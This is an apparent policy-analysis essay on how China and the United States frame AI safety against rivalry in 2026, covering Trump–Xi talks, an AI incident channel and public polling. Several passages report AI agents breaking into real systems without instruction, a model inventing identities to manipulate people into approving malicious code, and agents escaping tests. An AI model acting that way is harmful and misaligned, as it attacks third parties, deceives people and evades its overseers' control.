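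*Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian article that draws on the Guardian, also reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model as new threats. Chen argued that American forces' use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had changed how countries fight. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concludes in the article that China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than out of concern for humanity.

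Gao's conclusion fits Chen's essay well, but Chen is a spy chief, and his job is to think about adversaries. The head of an American intelligence agency would probably write a similar essay, and nobody would take it to represent all American opinion. Still, Chen's essay shows that the rivalry framing appears in official Chinese writing for domestic readers, where it is softened much less than in speeches to foreign guests.

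### What Chinese researchers say

Some Chinese scientists worried about loss of control before their leaders spoke of it. In March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of computer science's highest award, signed a statement of red lines in Beijing with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A government that adopted this rule would have to forbid the fully automated AI research that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter.

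Experts close to the regulator describe the danger similarly. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, he says it brings "existential risks" into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behavior. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). He believes the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

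Wang lists three referent objects, from the state up to humanity, and nothing in the list suggests that protecting one might harm another. He was writing on the Cyberspace Administration's website, where he would not be expected to raise such conflicts. The order resembles the rivalry-first accounts that Buzan and Wæver's theory predicts, though a list in a commentary is weak evidence.

Other writers use "control" in a broader sense. Arcesati describes an essay that the Party's leading theory journal printed the day before Xi's speech, in which human control includes preserving people's judgment and power. She contrasts this with the Western debate, which concentrates on existential risk from superintelligence. The difference may be shrinking, since in November the journal published a warning about human survival.

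At the Shanghai conference, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, found that the smaller sessions focused on practical questions about AI agents, such as whether humanoid robots should carry ID numbers from manufacture to retirement so that officials could monitor them. Such a register would appeal both to engineers who want to recover runaway systems and to police.

### Sincere, tactical or both?

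The best evidence that the concern is sincere comes from documents for Chinese readers. The Cyberspace Administration launched Framework 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than a week later at the UN General Assembly, where China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through the world's economies. Ten days after the launch, a standards body invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks, which officials would hardly need if they only wanted to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly a guide for Chinese ministries and developers, although the regulators also published an English translation.

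The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's too. Any state has this motive, but it should be especially strong for a government that tries to control so much else.

China's binding rules for companies are less reassuring. An earlier version of the framework led to standards for labeling AI-generated content, now in effect, but these serve the Party's old interest in what people read and see. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules to date. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes for DigiChina that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. Chinese testing of the most advanced models also lagged behind American testing in late 2025. Anthropic found that few Chinese laboratories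 publish safety evaluations, though it competes with them. But Congress hasn't passed a binding rule on loss of control either, so the lack of one in China doesn't prove that officials there are insincere.

People who see the safety language as diplomacy can point out that it regularly accompanies complaints about American policy. Xi announced the 2023 Initiative one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, though at a summit China had planned long before. In February 2025, after Vice President JD Vance accused authoritarian regimes of misusing AI, Guo said in a single answer that Beijing valued AI security and opposed stretching the concept of national security (The Nation, *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*). In June 2026 another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI a challenge for all humanity and warned against turning it into an arena of confrontation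 (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

This diplomacy is probably aimed at countries other than the United States. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing intends WAICO to counterbalance Western-led bodies and get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks free Chinese models offer a rare chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology, because few open American models are as cheap. Lu suggests that Chinese officials talk more about safety now because their companies' models are approaching the best in the world, and foreign customers and governments expect a leader in AI to share their concerns. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing will keep its promises of equality when they conflict with its politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own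 language model to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

A government that only wanted the chip controls gone could complain about unfairness, as Chinese officials often do, without mentioning loss of control. When Washington threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce argued that companies in both countries use the technique (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Warnings about loss of control also create a problem for Beijing, because once Xi has said that AI must always stay under human control, foreigners can ask why Chinese companies publish powerful models that nobody can recall.

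The evidence best fits a mixture of motives. Chinese officials appear to want control of AI for its own sake, and their diplomats have found that the same concern makes a good argument against export controls. It is less clear what officials mean by control. Arcesati notes that the Chinese word for "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She isn't convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers do, and the public record contains little evidence of it. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in the models themselves, but it is a single phrase.

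Schaefer expects Chinese regulators to test models more heavily before release and to tighten the rules on what companies may publish. If they delayed a leading Chinese model because it had tried to evade human control, while American rivals went ahead, that would be much stronger evidence than any speech that Beijing takes loss of control seriously. The view that Beijing raises the risk for diplomatic reasons would be more plausible if Washington lifted the chip controls and Chinese leaders then stopped mentioning loss of control.

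### The three tests

Loss of control and American containment mostly shape different Chinese measures. China would have founded WAICO, offered training places and campaigned against chip controls even if nobody in Beijing had worried about loss of control, and Framework 2.0 would still recommend circuit breakers if the American controls didn't exist. Xi's speech links the two threats in one paragraph, but few measures depend on both. MAIM and Anthropic's proposals connect rivalry with safety more closely.

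Beijing usually puts development ahead of safety when the two conflict. Sheehan and Singer reached that conclusion in 2025, before Xi gave safety more prominence, but Schaefer found in July 2026 that Xi still wasn't ready to give up open-source AI despite the dangers. The framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only remedy is to strengthen assessments of how flaws spread. None of the texts offers to slow development, partly because the best-known American proposal for slowing down came with demands to restrict China. An offer of equal limits for both countries would better test whether Beijing would slow down for safety.

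Chinese officials called for human control of AI and opposed technology barriers both before and after DeepSeek's breakthrough, and under two American presidents. Xi was still promoting "AI for all" at the November 2026 summit. This message has persisted partly because China hasn't changed leaders and partly because China gives up little by opposing American barriers.

Beijing's position would be harder to sustain if China succeeded in AI. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, and she can't tell whether the motive is safety concerns or fear of leaking know-how. If Beijing did this in the name of national security, developing countries that had built on those models could make the same complaint about Beijing that Xi now makes about Washington.

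## What did the 2026 Trump–Xi talks on AI settle?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. They set no limits on the AI either country may build. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

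### What put AI on the agenda

The two governments had talked about AI once before, in Geneva in 2024, and made no progress. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

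On the eve of the Beijing summit, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the chances had improved. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software security holes that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Chinese researchers had also begun to test for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said results from the Shanghai AI Laboratory resembled his company's.

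In the spring, the worry was that people would misuse AI. Over the summer, AI agents broke into real systems without anyone telling them to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. All the developers were American, so for once Beijing had more reason than Washington to ask what the other side's laboratories were doing.

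### Beijing: an agreement to talk

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Four days after Trump left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). According to Fudan University, the summit helped to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more reserved, describing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

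The dialogue took a while to start. In July, Reuters reported that officials planned to meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It would be the first such dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The plan covered both tensions over the AI race and the risks of advanced models. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators expected more American restrictions to follow the talks. They also treated a conversation about a shared danger as evidence of who was winning, claiming that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race.

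### Washington: one agreement, two texts

The September summit followed two weeks of argument over Amodei's call to slow AI development. Trump had described the call as a gift to China, while Chinese state media had described it as a gift to the United States. Before Xi arrived, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

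Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent met Chinese negotiators the weekend before the summit and, on AI, concentrated on the incident channel. The meeting was mainly about trade, but a Xinhua story in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), put AI in its headline. Both governments probably counted this meeting as the first round, since they later announced the date of the "next" exchange.

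At the summit Xi proposed that the two sides "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" and keep the technology under human control. Misuse and loss of human control are separate dangers, and misuse is easier for rivals to discuss because the culprits are criminals. The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day.

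| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

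The substance of the two texts matches almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, repeated the terms. Neither government mentioned loss of control, testing or limits in these passages.

The two governments differ on the name. The White House presented "super intelligence" (SI) as a joint decision, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but the State Council kept using "AI". In a statement carried by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording, without adopting it. The difference is harmless while Washington uses SI to mean AI in general. If a later administration returned to the usual meaning, an "SI incident" might have to involve a superintelligence, and incidents involving existing AI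 would then go unreported.

### What the incident channel would have to do

Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a Chinese hospital network. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers and have to guess whether the US government ordered it. With a working channel, an American official could prevent retaliation by telling them that it was an accident, which company ran the agent and how to block it.

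Berkowitz points out that the two governments haven't made clear which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone," the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, but the hotline differed in that a missile launch needed no definition. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, said officials were still expected to settle the channel's details in the following days.

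The US government also has to learn of an agent's escape before it can warn Beijing, and the companies that run the agents usually find out first. Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would require them to report incidents, and California's SB 53 usually gives them 15 days to do so.

A state that attacked a rival on purpose could also use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Under MAIM, the strategy of deterrence by sabotage, states would have a strong reason to make an attack look like an accident. Even an honest report has a drawback, because it reveals what a model can do and how badly its developer guarded it. These are reasons to exchange evidence along with the message. The channel is still useful, because without it each side would have to guess in every case.

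### Bessent before Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

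Testing before release was new compared with the September texts, and Singer had recommended in May that the talks begin there. Governments don't yet have standard tests, which Singer compared to selling cars without agreed crash tests. Officials could, for example, compare how they organize red teams. Singer would have them share neither the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data nor the specialist knowledge that might help someone misuse biology. Since companies know the most about their own models, Singer wants the American side to work closely with them.

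Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries and said they had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". Most of the speech was about trade. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he described a Board of Trade working toward lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and promised purchases of soybeans and coal.

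It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he still expected it to happen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, which could loosely count as the exchange, but Bessent had described experts meeting to compare tests, the more useful half of the dialogue. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced such a meeting.

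### Shenzhen and an understanding that nobody wrote down

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua account in which Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In his Shenzhen speech, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and called superintelligence "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed watching.

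The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also a Reuters report, quotes him and says that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

No written statement from the talks includes the understanding Bessent described, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention armies. At a press conference, Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details that would confirm the account. After the September summit, the White House claimed an agreement on the name "super intelligence", which Beijing only partly acknowledged, so there is reason to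 wait for a Chinese version of what Bessent described. In November 2024, the Biden White House announced in writing that Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover far more decisions, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

Its content is also uncertain, because Bessent described it in two ways. He spoke of "any" military decision that AI makes, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would require a person to approve each target a drone selects, while the second would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must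 stay with people. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would satisfy a vague rule on human involvement.

### The race in the same weeks

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover data centers in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power, a gap Fist and colleagues had listed among the reasons America's advantage was shrinking. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under license. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

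The Pentagon was also preparing for war with less human involvement. On 30 September, five days after the Washington summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times. The command could comply with the narrow version of the understanding, but probably not with the broad one.

At the press conference where he mentioned joint guardrails, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" and told reporters to remember it. Frudd is the source for that quotation, which nearly repeats what Trump said about AI in September. After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks are consistent if "globalist" means rules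 from an international body and Trump would accept rules that he had negotiated with Xi himself. They also suggest that the rules would have to cost little.

### "Two very different" matters?

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while trying to win the race. In Frudd's account, he answered that there were "two very different" components. The United States had to stay ahead in AI, he said, and the military understanding was a separate matter. Reuters reports the same argument, including that a human role in major operations has "nothing to do with competition".

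He is largely right. A rule that a general must approve an attack doesn't limit how many chips Anthropic or DeepSeek can use. The country with the better model could follow the rule without giving up its lead, and the country behind would gain nothing in the race by breaking it. Both also have a selfish reason to follow it, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

The separation is weaker on the battlefield. Liao says China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. If speed wins battles, waiting for a person's approval is a disadvantage, and a commander who suspects the other side has stopped waiting will want to stop too. As in the assurance game, restraint makes sense for each side only if it expects restraint from the other. Neither side has proposed a way to check, and finding one would be hard because a weapon can look the same whether or not a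 person approves its targets.

Bessent himself didn't keep the subjects apart. In the same interview he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This turned part of the shared danger back into an argument for winning. He may have meant that criminals prefer Chinese models, which are often free to download. But "any" is wrong, because American AI agents carried out the summer's most prominent break-ins, which were among the reasons for having an incident channel.

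### Compartmentalization

Bessent was describing a form of compartmentalization, which the Palme Commission had wanted for nuclear arms talks and Singer recommends for AI. Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks and have Washington refuse any "chips for safety" deal that relaxed export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer also considers a grand bargain to end the competition unrealistic and undesirable.

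Compartmentalization is the easiest way for the two framings to coexist in politics, because nobody has to decide which danger is greater. A president can point to the channel when speaking to people who fear a runaway agent, and to the chip rules when speaking to people who fear China. Neither government has to trust the other or admit that it is behind. Compartmentalization also keeps safety work from being used as leverage, which Sheehan wants to avoid.

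The events of November are modest evidence that it works. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on Monday, and on Thursday Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that the Chinese summary described relations as generally stable. But Beijing had other reasons to stay friendly. Xi was the host, a tariff truce was due to expire within two months, and if Bessent is right about the few H200 orders, the best chips still on sale mattered less to China than Washington assumed.

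Beijing has also let disputes over Taiwan interrupt talks on other subjects. It suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it halted talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. If China cancelled an AI dialogue for the same reason, the two governments might have no channel open when an AI agent escapes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before that happens. A channel that engineers use every month for small incidents would be harder to cut off than one reserved for catastrophes.

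Officials cannot handle AI safety separately from competition with China when one measure affects both. The clearest example is a limit on the size of training runs. People who fear losing control of AI see the limit as a way to prevent a system nobody can manage, while people who fear China see it as freezing or erasing the American lead. Officials therefore cannot negotiate it purely as a safety measure.

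A limit on training would also bring chip controls into the talks. China would ask why it should accept the limit while Washington was already denying it the hardware, and would probably demand relief on chips in return. This is close to the deal that Singer wants to exclude. Excluding such deals makes narrow talks possible, but it also makes a training limit, the strongest safety measure, harder to reach. Singer could reasonably reply that Washington and Beijing are nowhere near such a limit, and that officials who have never compared tests can't negotiate a limit.

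| Measure | Effect on the race | Can the two governments keep it separate? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Small, though a report reveals something about a model | Mostly | Agreed, with no public details |
| Comparing test methods | Small if both sides withhold sensitive material | Mostly | Expected by Bessent, but no announcement |
| People in military decisions | A slower side may lose a battle | Partly | Reported by Bessent, nothing in writing |
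| Required tests before release | Months of delay for the leader | With difficulty | No agreement |
| Limit on training | Freezes or ends the lead | No | No agreement |

The talks have only got as far as measures that barely affect the AI race. Those are sensible places to start, and a misunderstanding about a rogue agent could be very dangerous. But the talks give little evidence of whether either government would accept a delay out of fear for humanity, because nobody at the summits asked them to.

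### The three tests

The incident channel reflects both threats more clearly than most of the larger proposals do. It is needed because AI agents can act unexpectedly, and because the United States and China don't trust each other enough for a Chinese hospital to telephone the American company without anyone fearing a military response. The chip rules of 16 November, by contrast, would be the same without any concern about loss of control.

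The talks have shown little about which threat would take priority if the two conflicted, because officials chose measures that avoid a conflict. Trump's comments suggest that the threat from China would probably come first for him. He would leave AI "exactly where it is" and accept rules that don't destroy much value, and he considers winning decisive. Xi asks for human control at every meeting but hasn't offered to slow any Chinese project to achieve it.

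The talks have survived some shocks. According to Bessent, the Nvidia scandal did not come up between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither a crisis over Taiwan nor a serious attack by a runaway agent has tested the channel yet. It may also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Bessent told his New York audience that their relationship now defines relations between the two countries. A new president could let an unwritten understanding lapse without having to withdraw from anything.

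## Which framing do audiences and officials favour when they hear both?

Most Americans worry about losing control of AI and also want their country to stay ahead of China. When pollsters make them choose, they usually choose safety. American officials have mostly acted on the rivalry, tightening chip controls while safety bills stalled. The polls may exaggerate the difference, because respondents give up nothing by choosing safety in a survey. No experiment appears to have compared a message about both threats with messages about each one alone, so the evidence on blended messages is indirect.

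### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans care about the rivalry when a pollster asks about it alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that spring. 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least that high. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House about the race. But a 6 is a lukewarm answer, and the questions didn't mention what the country might give up to lead.

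A Pew Research Center survey in June 2026 found less enthusiasm for American leadership in AI, which 43 percent called extremely or very important, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. It also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was (Pew Research Center, 2026). A politician who claims that America is losing the race is therefore telling many people what they already believe, although tests of the models suggest that the United States is ahead.

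Far more people consider it important to keep AI under human control than to compete with China. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about control but differed about competition. Sixty-four percent of all respondents, and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast.

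A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had surveyed 2,051 adults about similar fears. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI, but many wanted to slow it down, which is roughly Amodei's position.

Other pollsters have made people choose between safety and staying ahead of China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes two surveys by Change Research, the polling firm where he works. In April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, and more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. In March 2025 a majority of 2,299 voters had also preferred stricter rules, but a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China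 down. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities and that most choose safety when they can't have both.

Mentioning China changes some minds. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, people said whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible or limited, then answered again after considering the threat of China leading in AI. The share who wanted the fastest development rose 14 points to 33 percent, but 50 percent still wanted limits. Asking the same people twice can suggest which answer the pollster expects, so the true effect may be smaller.

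Some of the highest numbers come from organizations that want regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That statement combines two claims and gives no reason to disagree. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll, sponsored by a coalition of artists' groups, in which guardrails on AI were more popular than leading China in technology. The sponsors' interests are a reason to discount the exact figures, but the AP-NORC and CBS polls point the same way.

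People outside the United States also want rules for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States.

### Do messages change minds?

An experiment can show what a message does by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. The only large one on AI and China appears to be in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 American adults. All of them read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

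- A National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- An article quoting Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An article quoting Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated a policy of investing more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race, and a policy of cooperating with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

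Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead did little, perhaps because many readers already agreed with it. The Hawking article gave the same warning as the Musk article but also did little, so the difference between them may be due to the speaker, the wording or chance.

Support for cooperation and support for more military AI were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives, and on average they favored cooperation. This suggests that people can comfortably support both policies until someone explains the trade-off, and that explaining it doesn't always increase support for rivalry. But the experiment was about the danger of war, not AI that escapes human control, and the survey was done before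 ChatGPT's release.

A proper test of the blended message would need four groups, with one reading about China, one about loss of control, one about both and one about neither. Researchers would then ask everyone for their views on regulation, a slowdown and a treaty with China. By a standard rule of thumb, they would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, which a well-funded polling organization could manage.

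The nearest thing to a blended message in 2026 was a script that the research firm Engagious tested in July and August. In focus groups, conservative and liberal men and women reacted to the message as they heard it (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The recommended script moves from present problems such as lost jobs to catastrophic risks and then to remedies. These include federal testing and a kill switch, which guard against loss of control, and stronger export controls on chips, a tool of the rivalry with China.

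In the first round, the firm quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals more than conservatives. In the second, it described the attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified and no longer found catastrophic risk implausible.

The firm credits the Hugging Face story for the change, but it also rewrote other parts of the script and acknowledged that the warnings sounded like science fiction. Nobody heard the second script without the story, so the groups can't show how much of the effect came from it. They also can't show whether mentioning export controls won over anyone who would otherwise have rejected the safety measures. In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

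### What official texts show

Officials' views are harder to measure because researchers have mostly studied their documents. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* used thirty themes to label passages in twenty-five American statements, then counted how often two themes occurred together. The table gives some of the counts.

| Theme | Passages that also mention an adversary | Passages that also mention catastrophe |
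|---|---|---|
| Security | 25 | 29 |
| Control | 13 | 41 |
| Regulation | 1 | 19 |
| Militarization | 18 | 0 |

The two framings share the language of security, but otherwise they mostly occupy different passages. Writers who discussed military uses of AI mentioned adversaries and never catastrophe, while those who discussed regulation mentioned catastrophe and almost never adversaries. If these documents are typical, few official or expert writers explain how the two threats fit together. (The theme of control may be ambiguous, since it could cover both controlling AI and controlling exports.)

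One paper suggests that an institution's job shapes its language. It compares Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president. Regulation accounts for about 20 percent of the labels in the order and 3 percent in the report. Militarization accounts for about 2 percent in the order and 11 percent in the report, which mentions China 696 times. The paper also found more threat language in documents from Trump's first term and more risk language in those from Biden's, but it covered too few documents to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution.

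The Biden administration also shows why word counts are poor evidence of decisions. A researcher who looked only at the executive order would have concluded that regulation mattered most to Biden's officials, but a year earlier they had imposed sweeping chip controls on China. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, ideas about AGI became popular in policy circles, including that it would arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Slowing China's progress by restricting its supply of chips then became the center of American policy. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, while the chip controls remained after Biden left office.

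*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. It scores pairs of words by how often they appear within 15 words of each other, where 0 means as often as chance would predict and 1 means always. In the EU's texts, "safety" scores highest with "health" (0.52), and in the American texts it scores highest with "robustness" (0.38). The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, scores highest with "stability" (0.24).

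Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU uses it to certify products, the United States to manage system failures, and China to protect social order. If they are right, Trump and Xi could sincerely agree to keep AI under human control and still disagree about what their officials should do.

The American result rests on very little text. The two closest words, "robustness" and "reliability", each seem to occur only once in the American documents. The paper's data put "robustness" in exactly 15 overlapping stretches of 15 words, which is the number a single occurrence would produce. The scoring method favors rare words that happen to appear near the target word. The European result is much firmer because "health" occurs dozens of times, and the Chinese result falls between the two. The paper is also a preprint, and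 Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe rules as written, which officials may not enforce.

We can't tell from either study which framing officials prefer when the two conflict. It would be better to trace a decision, such as whether to grant an export license or delay a safety test, and find out which arguments officials used in private. Until someone does that, officials' actions are better evidence than their words, and their actions in 2025 and 2026 favored the China framing.

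### Why a blended message might turn into rivalry

Securitization theory predicts that the rivalry framing will win because it already has an enemy and an audience. RAND's survey supports this. People who knew more about AI cared more about America leading but were no more or less worried about China leading. Concern about China apparently comes from people's view of the country, so a politician can appeal to it without explaining AI. Loss of control took more explaining, because the conservatives in Engagious's groups found catastrophe hard to believe until they heard about Hugging Face.

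By September 2026 the public no longer fitted this prediction, since far more people prioritised human control than competition. The rivalry framing has a more durable advantage inside the government, where the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the export control bureau already have staff, money and a reason to watch China. By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have set up a testing program without any new funds.

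Remedies for the rivalry with China are also national and quick. The Commerce Department could tighten the chip rules by itself in November, while a testing law needs Congress and a treaty needs China as well. Public support also weakens when a remedy involves other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 55 percent supported coordinating AI standards with allies. But testing American models is a national remedy too, and 65 percent preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review. The appeal of quick, national remedies therefore explains the difficulty of a treaty better than it explains the failure of safety bills at home, where politicians had used the rivalry to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

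Fear of cheating better explains the lack of a treaty. Only 4 percent of people polled by America's New Majority Project had a great deal of trust that the Chinese Communist Party would comply. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 citizens, 53 percent said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese ones and 10 percent said they should. The suspicion is partly specific to AI, since 39 percent were willing to share medical research. In the same survey, 35 percent wanted closer relations with China and 15 percent wanted more distant ones.

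Distrust doesn't always lead people to reject limits, though. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, yet most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Wagman's case for verification depends on people reacting this way, but this evidence comes from only a handful of people. In the polls, worries about China sway a minority of voters, though a minority can be enough to block a treaty in the Senate.

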